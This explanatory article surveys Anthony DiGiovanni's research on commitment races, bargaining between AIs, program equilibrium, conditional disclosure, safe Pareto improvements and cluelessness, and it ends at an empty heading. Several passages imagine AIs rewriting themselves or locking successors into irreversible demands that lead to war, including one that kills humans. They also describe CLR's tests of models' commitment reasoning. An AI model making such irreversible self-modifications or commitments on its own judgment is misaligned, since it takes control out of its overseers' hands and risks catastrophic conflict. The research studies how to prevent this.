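# Anthony DiGiovanni's work on commitment games and cluelessness

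## Who is Anthony DiGiovanni, and why might rational agents still fight?

Anthony DiGiovanni is a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a UK charity that works on s-risks, the risks of astronomical suffering from advanced AI. He has an MA in statistics from the University of Michigan and was a CLR summer research fellow in 2020. CLR's *Team* page now lists him as research lead for safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave all of them better off regardless of their original strategies.

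DiGiovanni's writing has two strands. In the first, he asks why rational agents, including AIs, might fight when a deal would leave both better off, and which commitments could prevent it. This strand runs from 2023 work with Jesse Clifton on disclosing private information only to players whose commitments meet set conditions, to the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda on safe Pareto improvements. The second strand begins with posts from July 2024 and January 2025 in which he questions whether beliefs should be precise probabilities. In a sequence he started in June 2025, he argues that we understand the total consequences of our actions too coarsely for impartial altruism to favour any action over another.

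### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's decision. Suppose that mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector gets 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Each player then does better by defecting whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 2 instead of 0 if the other defects. So both defect. This result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. But it is not Pareto-efficient. An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other outcome is better for someone and worse for no one, and here mutual cooperation would be better for both players.

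In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way out, which Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had also found in the 1980s. Each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program before it moves. Suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. The two copies cooperate and each player earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets 2 at best, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz named this a program equilibrium. The method is fragile, because one extra space in either program makes the two different, and both then defect.

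The game of Chicken is harder. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve. The first number in each cell is your payoff.

| | Other driver swerves | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **You dare** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Every outcome except the crash is Pareto-efficient, but the drivers disagree about which one they want. This makes Chicken a bargaining problem. Chicken also rewards whoever commits first. If you throw your steering wheel out of the window and the other driver sees it, their best reply is to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019) generalised this point in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. Agents who care only about consequences will give in to a commitment they have already learned about, so each wants to commit before learning about the other's. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

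In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs think about bullying and then rewrite themselves to punish it heavily. One treats any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for dividing gains, as bullying, while the other uses a rival formula, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and become locked into war over the difference. He answers the objection that intelligent agents would see this coming by arguing that the pressure to commit early pushes them to commit before they have finished thinking.

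### Why a wasteful fight can be a reasonable gamble

DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict for the most part. Many people who write about AI go further, with arguments that make this look close to certain for artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with broad, human-like competence. DiGiovanni (2023) disputes those arguments in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, which he posted that August on the website LessWrong. The "rationalists" of the title are an online community that grew up around LessWrong, and the community's best-known figure is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

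The simplest of those arguments is that fighting destroys things, so there is always some deal both sides would have preferred, and rational agents should find it. DiGiovanni answers that this judges the fight ex post, by how things turned out, but agents have to choose ex ante, based on what they know at the time.

Suppose two sides dispute a prize worth 10, and fighting costs each of them 1. Each privately believes it has a 70% chance of winning. The expected value of fighting, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities, is 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 for each side. No division of 10 gives both of them 6, so they fight. One ends up with 9 and the other with −1, and a split of 9.5 and 0.5 would have been better for both. They could have avoided the fight by dividing the prize according to their real chances of winning, but each side's strength is private information, and each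 has reason to suspect the other of bluffing.

Better information would not completely solve the problem. If a fight would do enough harm, we would both be better off with a deal in which I take nearly everything. I therefore have an incentive to demand nearly everything before I hear your demand, because waiting gives up my chance to influence you, and you have the same incentive.

This is why DiGiovanni distinguishes bargaining problems from collective action problems. In a collective action problem, such as the usual reading of the Prisoner's Dilemma, everyone agrees on the outcome to aim for and needs only a mechanism to reach it. Program equilibrium is such a mechanism, and he finds it plausible that AGIs could build it. In a bargaining problem, the agents want different efficient outcomes, and making them all more capable doesn't guarantee that they will resolve this disagreement.

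Even the Prisoner's Dilemma can turn into a bargaining problem once programs can toss coins together. In a separate comment, DiGiovanni imagines a program that insists on a biased coin flip. With the payoffs above, such a program might demand that you both cooperate 70% of the time and that you cooperate while it defects the other 30%. It would average 3.6 and you would average 2.1. The program's owner knows you would still prefer that to the 2 you get from mutual defection.

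### Committing to a fair demand

The usual rationalist answer is to commit to a fair demand and to reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni calls this the Fair Policy and considers people's faith in it the most important misconception on his list. Suppose a fair deal would give each side 10, but the other agent demands 15, leaving you 4. You accept with a probability just below two thirds, and otherwise you both get nothing. The other agent now expects slightly less than 10 from demanding 15, so it does better to be fair.

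Refusing to let your demand depend on the other side's protects you from exploitation by an agent who adapts to your policy. DiGiovanni questions whether you should count on meeting such an agent. The other agent may refuse to adapt for a similar reason. It may expect most agents to give way to an unconditional demand, and so make a large one.

The policy would also work if nearly every agent capable of high-stakes bargaining adopted it. But if they must commit before they can talk, each would need reason to think that its own choice of the Fair Policy determines what the others choose, which requires them all to reason in nearly the same way. DiGiovanni accepts that very capable agents often converge on the most effective method for a problem. But in bargaining, the most effective method depends on whom you expect to meet, and agents with different histories will have adapted to different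 opponents. Agents also might not be very capable when they commit, because a race to commit rewards moving early. Even two agents who use the same decision theory may model the situation differently. Elsewhere DiGiovanni cites Sylvester Kollin's argument that no real agent can compute what the ideal theory recommends, so each has to approximate, and agents who are not exact copies are extremely unlikely to use the same approximations.

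A commenter called interstice objected that a fair bargainer needs no such deep link with its counterpart. It could read the counterpart's source code and see that it will refuse an excessive demand, or it might have learned that most agents accept only roughly fair splits. DiGiovanni agreed that both were important possibilities. But an agent who has committed to a high demand can use the same reasoning and expect the fair bargainer to read its code and back down. And if some agents may already have committed to high demands, insisting on fairness against everybody is risky too. The exchange suggests that the Fair Policy is a sensible bet but not guaranteed to work. DiGiovanni would probably accept that description, since he says that hawkish demands are generally riskier than fair ones, which a wider range of agents will accept.

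### Successive counteroffers

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky offers a cleverer proposal for agents who honestly disagree about what is fair. He imagines four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given earlier. If both agents always cooperate, each gets 12, and if both always defect, each gets 8. You consider (12, 12) fair, while the other agent thinks fairness requires 11 for you and 13 for itself. If you accept (11, 13), you give every future partner a reason to develop a skewed idea of fairness. But you can safely accept something like (10, 11), because both of you then get less than you think is fair, and the other agent gains nothing from its unusual views.

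Each side can therefore prepare a descending list of offers. In Yudkowsky's example, the offers are (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98), so each step lowers the other side's payoff a little and the offering side's somewhat more. Unless someone's idea of fairness is wildly skewed, the two lists should meet at an outcome much better than outright conflict.

Stuart Armstrong suggested in the comments that each side should receive what the *other* side thinks it deserves. In the example, that gives (11, 12), which is better for both sides than (10, 11). Another commenter pointed out that under Armstrong's rule the other agent gets the same payoff whether it treats you well or badly, so you are relying on its goodwill. Yudkowsky's small penalty exists to avoid that.

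DiGiovanni agrees that Yudkowsky's procedure avoids conflict without rewarding greed if both sides take part, but he worries that one of them may stay out. He imagines an AI called Friendly, which shares human goals, and one called Clippy, which does not. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down without the procedure, and it does not mind conflict very much. Clippy opts out because, if it joined, Friendly would know that the worst kind of fight was ruled out and might open with a bolder demand.

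Friendly could promise not to ask for more if Clippy joins than it would have asked for otherwise. Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had not joined, which is harder than checking most promises. DiGiovanni adds that Clippy probably should not be so confident in the first place. The case for opting out depends on that confidence, so the example shows how the procedure can fail without showing that it often would.

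### Updateless agents

Another rationalist hope is that sufficiently wise agents need not race to commit. An updateless agent follows whatever policy its past self would, on reflection, have wanted to commit to, and ignores information that would weaken its bargaining position. It would ignore the news that the other driver has thrown out the steering wheel, so it has no need to commit first.

DiGiovanni thinks it is a big assumption that an agent could behave like this when it matters and convince others that it will. He accepts that, if an agent could do both, updatelessness would prevent foolish commitments, such as one made only because the agent never thought of an obvious compromise. But two updateless agents could still clash, because each would ignore the other's demand. They would be back in Chicken with both drivers choosing at the same time.

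Suppose you face the payoffs in the table and are 60% sure that the other driver will swerve. Daring has an expected value of 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8, and swerving has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so you dare. If the other driver is equally confident that you will swerve, they dare too, and you both get 0. Neither of you miscalculated. With these payoffs, you will crash whenever each of you is more than 50% sure that the other will swerve.

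The drivers can still crash even if each foresees the other's reasoning. If both expect the other to dare, both will swerve, but a driver who foresees that will want to dare. The beliefs of two identical drivers are consistent only if each dares with a probability of one half. Each then expects 1.5 from either choice, and they crash one time in four. DiGiovanni makes only the weaker claim that nothing guarantees that two agents will start from the same beliefs. In a later review of his post, he went further and called "equilibrium" a misleading frame for game theory. He also wrote there that he now saw deeper mistakes in the rationalist worldview, chiefly in how it treats knowledge and probability. His other strand of work starts from those concerns.

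*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that an artificial superintelligence could escape the other side's influence by not simulating the other side until it had made its own commitment. Within four days the author reported a potentially fatal flaw and fell back on the smaller claim that, if the two commitments overlap only a little, the method might keep the overlap from escalating to disaster.

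### Causal and acausal reasoning

Much of the optimism that DiGiovanni criticises draws on acausal decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the action whose effects it expects to be best. Under an acausal theory, it also counts what its action is evidence for, or what follows logically from it, even if the action doesn't cause those things. The standard test is Newcomb's problem. You can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that you would take both. A causal reasoner takes both boxes because the contents are already fixed, while an acausal reasoner takes only the closed one and usually gets $1 million.

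Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a fellow theorist, favour a family of acausal views called logical decision theory (LDT), in which an agent treats its choice as settling what every instance of its decision procedure does. Philosophers have been unenthusiastic about LDT. A referee recommended major revisions to Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on one version of it, and the journal rejected the paper, according to the referee's published report, *On Functional Decision Theory*. DiGiovanni is very sympathetic to taking one box and is not a partisan of the causal side. He says that he had to be dragged into accepting some of what follows.

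He argues that cooperation through source code needs no acausal theory. Someone who chooses a program to submit knows that the other program will read it, and reading is ordinary cause and effect. The same holds for more robust programs than Tennenholtz's. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) uses programs that reason about each other by mathematical proof. The basic design cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. When two such programs meet, each one's cooperation depends on the other's, but Löb's theorem shows that both cooperate. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true *if it were provable*, then the system can prove the statement. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate,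 so it would be true. The system can prove this, so by the theorem it can prove that both cooperate. A causal reasoner can submit this program as well as anyone but, as DiGiovanni notes in another comment, still needs some way to verify that the code on display really governs the other agent's behaviour.

Soares has argued that situations like Newcomb's problem fill everyday life, because people constantly leak information about how they make decisions and others act on it. DiGiovanni replies with the Tickle Defence. An action may be correlated with some hidden trait, but once you account for what you already know about your own inclinations, taking the action tells you nothing new about that trait. In one of Soares's cases, a job candidate's manner shows the interviewer whether the candidate is going to be bold. Resolving beforehand to be bold causes a candidate to come across better, but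 a candidate who arrives shy cannot undo the first impression by reflecting that bold people tend to get hired. The defence assumes that people know themselves well enough to screen off the correlation. DiGiovanni finds this plausible for the cases at hand but cites no evidence for it. Another commenter, Chris_Leong, doubted the causal reading on the grounds that trying to cultivate a habit is not quite the same as being that kind of person.

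The last claim on the list is about competition. Rationalists often say that acausal reasoners "win", and infer that selection will favour them. In Soares's example, a market will offer one of two equally likely trades: either Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or the reverse. Agents who accept whichever trade comes up gain about $500,000 each on average. DiGiovanni points out that a causal reasoner can commit to this policy in advance and gain the same amount. He also cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues that, under some assumptions, a common family of learning algorithms can settle only on policies that take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

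This drew the most persistent objection in the comments, from interstice, who asked whether selection favors acausal decision theory if causal reasoners do well only by committing to act as LDT agents would. The test case was counterfactual mugging, in which someone tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands one way. If it lands the other way, they give you $10,000, provided that you are the kind of agent who would have paid. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so a causal reasoner would commit to it. DiGiovanni agreed about that case, but replied that an agent who had no chance to commit before learning that it lost the toss gains nothing by paying. He argued that selection rewards agents whose visible character leads others to treat them well, and that an agent only loses money by doing what *would have* helped had anyone been watching.

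Some of this dispute is about labels, namely whether a causal reasoner bound by many commitments still counts as causal. What matters for conflict is that in a commitment race the other side commits before seeing your commitment, so making a fair demand cannot cause it to behave well in return. DiGiovanni's case holds up well on this point. To refute it, a critic would have to show both that selection produces acausal reasoners and that their decisions are so tightly linked that one agent's fairness ensures the other's.

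### Why not leave the problem to the AIs?

A different, practical challenge from interstice was that future superintelligences will have every motive to solve these technical problems in decision theory and bargaining, and will know far more about their situation than we do. DiGiovanni conceded that researchers can leave some of the work to AIs, though less than interstice supposed. He argued that commitment races are subtle and that skill at other problems may not carry over to them, so early AGIs may not handle them better than human specialists. That reason weakens as AI systems improve at theory, but his other main reason still applies because it concerns what people do beforehand. Developers might build a bad bargaining policy into early systems, for instance by training them on the Fair Policy with no other safeguard, and a more capable successor might inherit commitments that it can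 no longer undo. He also suspected that cooperative commitments take time to make credible and that the work may need a head start, though he was unsure how much this mattered. By 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk had built its agenda around AIs' ability to bind themselves credibly, which could let them cooperate in ways now out of reach or lock in demands that no deal can satisfy.

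## Which commitments could prevent conflict, and what would they require?

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) show which commitments could prevent a war that starts because one side's strength is private information. In their example, adapted from earlier work on the causes of war, two countries dispute a territory. Country 1 offers country 2 a share without knowing whether country 2's army is weak or strong. If country 2 refuses, they fight. The winner takes the whole territory, and both sides suffer losses from the fighting.

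Suppose country 2 would win a war with probability 0.3 if it is weak and 0.7 if it is strong. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and country 1 thinks there is a 50% chance that country 2 is strong. Country 2's expected payoff from war is then 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 if it is weak and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 if it is strong. Each cell below lists country 1's payoff first.

| | Country 2 is weak | Country 2 is strong | Country 1's average |
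|---|---|---|---|
| **War** | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Offer of 0.6** | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Offer of 0.2** | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.6 (war) | 0.5 |
| **0.2 if weak, 0.7 if strong** | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.55 |

Country 1's best option is to gamble on an offer of 0.2. If country 2 is strong, it rejects the offer and fights, even though a split of 0.3 and 0.7 would have left each side 0.1 better off than fighting.

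The obvious remedy is for a strong country 2 to let inspectors in. Economists have known since the early 1980s that when parties can prove their private information, they often all end up revealing it. In this process, called unravelling, the strongest types prove their strength, which makes silence a sign of weakness, so the next strongest want to prove theirs too. Unravelling can fail if disclosure has drawbacks, or if others can't tell whether a party has any proof to show.

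It fails in this example for a different reason. Country 2 has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors who verified its strength would also find out which. Without that information, country 1 would not risk a sneak attack, because it would lose more by hitting the wrong place than it would gain by hitting the right one. After an inspection, it could offer 0.6, just enough to prevent a war, and attack the weak point anyway. A strong country 2 would end up with less than the 0.6 it expects from fighting, so it keeps the inspectors out.

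Country 2 needs conditional disclosure. It could commit to admitting inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself to offer 0.7 when it finds a strong army and never to attack the weak point. Country 1 gains from accepting, so there is no war.

### Which outcomes such commitments can sustain

DiGiovanni and Clifton generalise this into a commitment game. Each player learns its type, and then all players simultaneously submit commitment devices. A device fixes its owner's action as a function of the other devices and a shared random signal. Earlier commitment games share this structure, but DiGiovanni and Clifton add a second function to the device, which determines which other players learn its owner's type. A device can withhold the type but cannot disclose a false one.

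Their main result is a folk theorem, a theorem about which payoffs players can sustain in equilibrium. In these games, those payoffs are exactly the ones that are feasible and interim individually rational.

Write t for the list of everyone's types, tⱼ for player j's type and t₋ⱼ for the types of the others. A payoff x is *feasible* if some joint plan μ, which assigns actions to every possible t and may use the shared signal, gives each type of each player that payoff on average:

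xⱼ(tⱼ) = E[uⱼ(t, μ) | tⱼ]

It is *interim individually rational* if, for each player j, the other players have a punishment plan τ that holds every type of player j to xⱼ or less, whatever action aⱼ it takes:

xⱼ(tⱼ) ≥ max over aⱼ of E[uⱼ(t, aⱼ, τ(t₋ⱼ)) | tⱼ]

"Interim" means that player j knows its own type but not the others'. The deal in the table's last row passes both tests. It is feasible because a simple plan produces it. It gives country 1 an average of 0.55, more than the 0.4 country 1 would average if country 2 did its worst and fought whatever its type. Country 2 gets 0.2 or 0.7 from the deal, depending on its type, and would expect 0.2 or 0.6 if it had to fight.

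To sustain such a payoff, every player submits a device with the same rule. If all the other devices are the agreed ones, the device discloses its owner's type and plays its part in μ. If one player submitted a different one, the device withholds the type from that player, discloses it to the others and plays its part in the punishment τ. The deviating player faces τ without knowing the others' types, as in the definition, so it can't expect more than xⱼ.

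The punishment would not always work if the punishers disclosed their types to the deviator. If country 2 let the inspectors in and only then punished country 1 for a bad offer, country 1 would already know where to strike. Peters and Szentes had earlier studied devices that disclose unconditionally, which sustain fewer outcomes for this reason. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than it could get under punishment, because the player would do better by submitting a different device and accepting the punishment.

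The theorem covers only the efficient payoffs that are also individually rational, although DiGiovanni and Clifton say that it covers every efficient payoff. Giving country 1 the whole territory, for example, is efficient, but a strong country 2 would rather fight than accept it.

Their theorem builds on a 2013 folk theorem by Françoise Forges, which has one more condition. Players in Forges's games cannot prove their types, so equilibrium payoffs must be incentive compatible, meaning that no type would do better by being treated as a different type. The deal in the last row breaks this condition, because a weak country 2 would pose as a strong one and collect 0.7. Leaving the weak point aside, any deal that always kept the peace would have to give both types the same share, and a strong country 2 won't take less than 0.6. Country 1 would keep at most 0.4, which is what it expects from war.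 If it thought country 2 was even slightly less than 50% likely to be strong, it would prefer war to every such deal.

Verifiable disclosure makes the condition unnecessary. A weak country 2 may prefer the deal meant for a strong one, but it can't disclose strength it doesn't have, and refusing to disclose triggers the punishment. Removing the condition helps well beyond this example. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them cannot always trade efficiently if the arrangement must also be incentive compatible.

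### A program that checks before it discloses

The devices in the theorem recognise each other by identity, so they are as fragile as Tennenholtz's matching programs. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore look for a program that responds to other programs' behaviour, starting from Caspar Oesterheld's εGroundedFairBot (2019). With a small probability ε, this program cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other player's program playing against it and does whatever that program does. When two copies meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates outright, and each earlier simulation then copies that cooperation, as do the original programs.

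Their own program is called εGroundedFairSIRBot, where SIR stands for "strategic information revelation". It has two decisions to make, how to act and whether to disclose. To choose an action, it normally goes through these steps:

1. It runs the other players' programs to see whether they disclose their types, and punishes if any of them does not.
2. It runs them again to see whether they would play their parts in the agreed plan, and punishes if any of them would not.
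3. If everyone passes, it plays its own part.

It makes both checks before deciding whether to disclose. If all the others pass, it reveals its owner's type to everyone. If someone fails, it still reveals the type to players who disclose to it and join in the punishment, because the punishers need to know each other's types.

Each check runs programs that make the same checks, so the program sometimes cooperates unconditionally to keep the simulations from going on forever. At each level of simulation, there is a chance ε that it discloses without checking anyone, or that it plays its part as soon as the others have disclosed, without checking how they would act. The simulations are certain to end once this happens at two levels in a row.

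The programs must share these random draws. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain why Oesterheld's original design fails with three players. A program that simulates both of its opponents with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average. With ε = 0.01 that is 1.98, so simulations multiply faster than separate coin tosses can end them. If all the programs at one level read the same random number, they all stop together. The programs also need shared draws when players have private information. A program can't play its part in the plan until it knows everyone's type, so the others have to disclose at the same moment.

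The programs can read the random numbers for their own level and the next, but they can't read their depth in the simulation. A program that could read its depth could cooperate in every simulation and then cheat in the real game.

Cooper and colleagues went on to show that, in games without private information, their programs can use shared randomness to sustain any feasible payoffs that are strictly better for each player than punishment. Without shared randomness, no program that works by simulation can reach the full range of equilibria that Tennenholtz's fragile programs allow in these games.

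Unconditional cooperation also makes the program slightly exploitable. Someone who submits a different program might be lucky enough to meet it at a moment when it isn't checking. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such a player can expect to gain at most

δ = ū((1 − ε)⁻² − 1),

where ū is the largest payoff available to anyone in the game. With ε = 0.01 and ū = 1, δ is about 0.02. The square appears because punishment is certain only if neither of the first two levels cooperates unconditionally, which has a probability of 0.99², or about 98%.

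A smaller ε makes cheating less profitable but prolongs the simulations. With ε = 0.01, any given pair of successive levels has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending the process, and the number of program calls grows exponentially with depth. Raising ε to 0.1 increases that chance to 1 in 100 but also raises δ to 0.23. The theorem guarantees that the programs eventually stop, but they may take too long to be useful.

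### What the scheme needs from the world

DiGiovanni and Clifton present this as an ideal standard for bargaining without a trusted third party, and wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems were transparent enough to meet it. As in any program equilibrium, players would need proof that the shared code is the code that runs. Sharing code could also reveal the secrets the program is supposed to protect. To prevent this, players could separate the code for strategy from the code that holds private information. AI agents could also place copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the devices permit. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

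Developers who work separately may build commitment devices that cannot verify one another. This is a serious worry for neural networks, because their commitments may be hidden in their parameters. A program that checks how other programs behave requires less coordination between developers than one that checks for an exact match in code, but the developers still have to make that behaviour legible.

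The players still have to choose among several efficient outcomes. In the war example, when country 2 is strong, both sides do better than war if country 2 gets a share between 0.6 and 0.8. If country 1 builds its device around a share of 0.65 for country 2, and country 2 builds its own around 0.75, each device treats the other as a deviation and punishes it. The countries then fight, even though both have a perfect means of disclosure. The folk theorem shows that peaceful equilibria exist, but it doesn't give the players a way to settle on the same one.

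DiGiovanni's later work focuses on this gap. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) leaves out private information because he doesn't expect it to change which interventions against AI conflict look most promising.

### When both sides demand 60%

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which CLR published in April 2026, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Because each takes a while to verify what the other has done, they are in a commitment race, and both may lock in the demand. They may also be unwilling to promise to back down from a clash, since that would invite high demands.

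A safe Pareto improvement leaves each side's demands unchanged but makes conflict less harmful. Two AIs might both still demand 60% but agree that, if bargaining fails, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Another version is a surrogate goal, which Oesterheld proposed at CLR in 2016. An agent gives its successor an otherwise pointless goal, so that anyone making threats will target that goal instead of something that matters. Neither approach requires the agents to agree on what is fair.

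In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask when agents would choose such a scheme for selfish reasons. They use renegotiation programs, each of which contains a default program that does whatever its owner would have done anyway. If the two defaults would produce an inefficient result and both programs propose the same improvement on it, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise they play their defaults. An offer to renegotiate changes the result only when the other side matches it, and the change leaves neither side worse off. So each player should be willing to make such an offer, provided that nobody treats that player worse for doing so.

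Two programs that propose different improvements would still end up fighting. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome that is efficient among those in the overlap. They prove that a player loses nothing by adding certain outcomes that raise the other side's payoff no higher than the least it could get in any efficient outcome, unless it was already doing better. When both players add these outcomes, each is guaranteed at least the payoff from its own worst efficient outcome. This pair of payoffs is called the Pareto meet minimum.

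In the Chicken table above, a driver gets 1, 2 or 3 in the efficient outcomes, so each driver is guaranteed 1 instead of the 0 from a crash. Nobody gains by provoking a crash to collect that 1, because swerving against a daring driver also gives 1. For the two AIs, an efficient division could give one of them nothing, so each is guaranteed only to end up no worse off than if it had surrendered its whole claim. That guarantee would prevent a ruinous war, but it is weak, and the paper also shows that players can fail to do any better.

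The proof doesn't need the players to predict each other correctly, which makes it stronger than a result about Nash equilibrium. But it does assume that they:

- can read each other's programs exactly
- know each other's payoffs
- commit independently and at the same time
- choose to renegotiate when they are indifferent
- are certain that the other side won't punish them for offering to renegotiate or for adding the modest outcomes.

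The last assumption matters most, and DiGiovanni has since found a problem with it. The published algorithm offers its fallback to any counterpart that uses the same kind of program, however aggressively that counterpart renegotiates. The counterpart then has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively, so it is hard to be certain that it won't. He thinks a conditional offer would probably fix this, but he had not confirmed it when the agenda came out.

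### What could stop agents from adopting them

Like Clippy, an agent might refuse a safe Pareto improvement because it expects others to bargain harder if it accepts. It might also suspect that the other side has already inflated its original demand, just as an insured driver may take more risks. The agenda considers two ways to rule this out. An AI could demand the same as it would if its counterpart had not joined the scheme, as Friendly might promise Clippy. Or it could demand the same as it would if it had known all along that the counterpart would not join. An AI can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not the other side joins, but only because it expected the scheme to soften any conflict. Had it known that the other side would stay out, it would have demanded 50%. CLR has not settled which condition a wary counterpart would insist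 on.

People could also accidentally prevent an AI from adopting a surrogate goal. Developers might, as a precaution, forbid it to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed the humans, no one could approve the change. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without help, but he considers the stakes too high to rely on that.

CLR tests current models for early signs of such mistakes. Some tests check whether a model endorses commitments that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement, including when a user asks for such commitments, and whether it fails to suggest a safe Pareto improvement where one would clearly help. Others cover misunderstandings of the concept, bad reasoning about other parties' incentives, overconfidence, and committing in a high-stakes situation without first looking into the alternatives. CLR plans to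 begin with simple chats and work up to negotiations between AI agents.

The findings so far are limited. The agenda reports, as an anecdotal impression from April 2026, that models were mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements even with plenty of background material. Newer models may already do better. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on models' willingness to make commitments that unwisely rule these schemes out, but gives no results and says that a staff shortage is slowing the work. *Evals for SPI-incompatible behavior and reasoning* (2026) covers how to run the tests and what should count as an unambiguous mistake. Even clear failures would be weak evidence about the systems that matter most, because the agenda acknowledges that nobody knows how well results from today's models will carry over to later ones.

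The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page also lists a newer post on why an agent might opt out. The post adds the worry that joining or refusing could affect how aggressive an agent appears. The page also lists DiGiovanni's plans for 2027, which he describes as likely but open to change as experts comment.

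## Can we compare the total consequences of our actions?

DiGiovanni thinks rationalists make two main deeper mistakes. The first is pragmatism about beliefs, the habit of choosing rules of reasoning by asking which of them "win". The second is uncritical acceptance of precise Bayesianism, the view that a rational person has an exact probability for every claim and revises it as evidence comes in. Both mistakes matter a great deal to impartial altruists, who give weight to everyone's welfare, however distant in space or time. If beliefs need not be exact, impartial altruists will find it much harder to say that one action is better than another.

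### Cluelessness and unawareness

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves calls one action "c-better" than another if its total consequences, through all of time, are better. The worry about cluelessness is that we can never have any idea which of two actions is c-better. Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. You delay other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and which sperm fertilises which egg. Different children are born, so everything they do is also a consequence of your stopping, and their lives matter far more than the road crossing.

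Greaves shows that such effects don't cancel out over time. If you toss a coin 10,000 times, stepping forward for heads and back for tails, you finish about 80 steps from your starting point on average, and this distance grows with more tosses. The effects do cancel out in *expected* value (EV), though. You have no more reason to think that helping the old lady leads to the better set of children than to the worse, so you give the two possibilities equal probability, and they add nothing to the difference in EV. Greaves calls this "simple" cluelessness and considers it harmless.

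In "complex" cluelessness, you have some reasons to think that one action's unforeseeable consequences are systematically better, other reasons to think that they are worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Andreas Mogensen's example compares a charity that hands out antimalarial bednets with one that grants wishes to sick children. Bednets might speed up population growth, which could bring more innovation, more strain on resources and fewer wild animals. Each of these has further effects, and we have no reason to think that they all cancel out.

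DiGiovanni's 2025 sequence, *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, focuses on one source of complex cluelessness, which is that we have imagined many possible outcomes only coarsely and others not at all. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that this is no deeper a problem for EV than ordinary uncertainty. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty we at least know what we are trading off. Suppose B saves two more lives than A in one scenario, while A saves one more life than B in a scenario three times as likely. A is better, even though we don't know which scenario we are in. But "misaligned AI takes over" covers a huge range of worlds that nobody has listed, some much better than others.

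A commenter, Vasco Grilo, objected that a die can also come to rest in countless positions, yet we can predict it well. DiGiovanni answered that a gambler cares only about the number on top, but the missing details matter to an impartial altruist, who cares about the welfare of every being.

### The three premises

DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (June 2026) restates the argument of the sequence as three premises. To *c-prefer* A to B is to prefer A because of an impartial altruistic comparison of their possible consequences.

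1. The normative premise: to justify c-preferring A, you must in some sense "expect" that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher EV. It is not enough that A looks good by some rule of thumb.
2. The conceptual premise: if you understand the possible consequences too coarsely, you have no argument for expecting this idealised self to rank A above B, below B or level with it. You should not represent the actions with exact EVs, nor should you always force yourself to make a "best guess" about which is better.
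3. The empirical premise: because of unawareness, our understanding of any pair of actions really is that coarse.

It follows that we are not justified in c-preferring any action to any other.

In September 2026, after a competition for critiques of the argument, DiGiovanni cleared up some misreadings. He explained that nobody has to know what the idealised self would conclude. If you have exactly as much reason to think it would arrive at an expected value of x as of −x, for every x, you should expect 0. He also accepts that there are impartial reasons to donate to an effective charity, but denies that the balance of reasons favours donating.

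### Beliefs without exact probabilities

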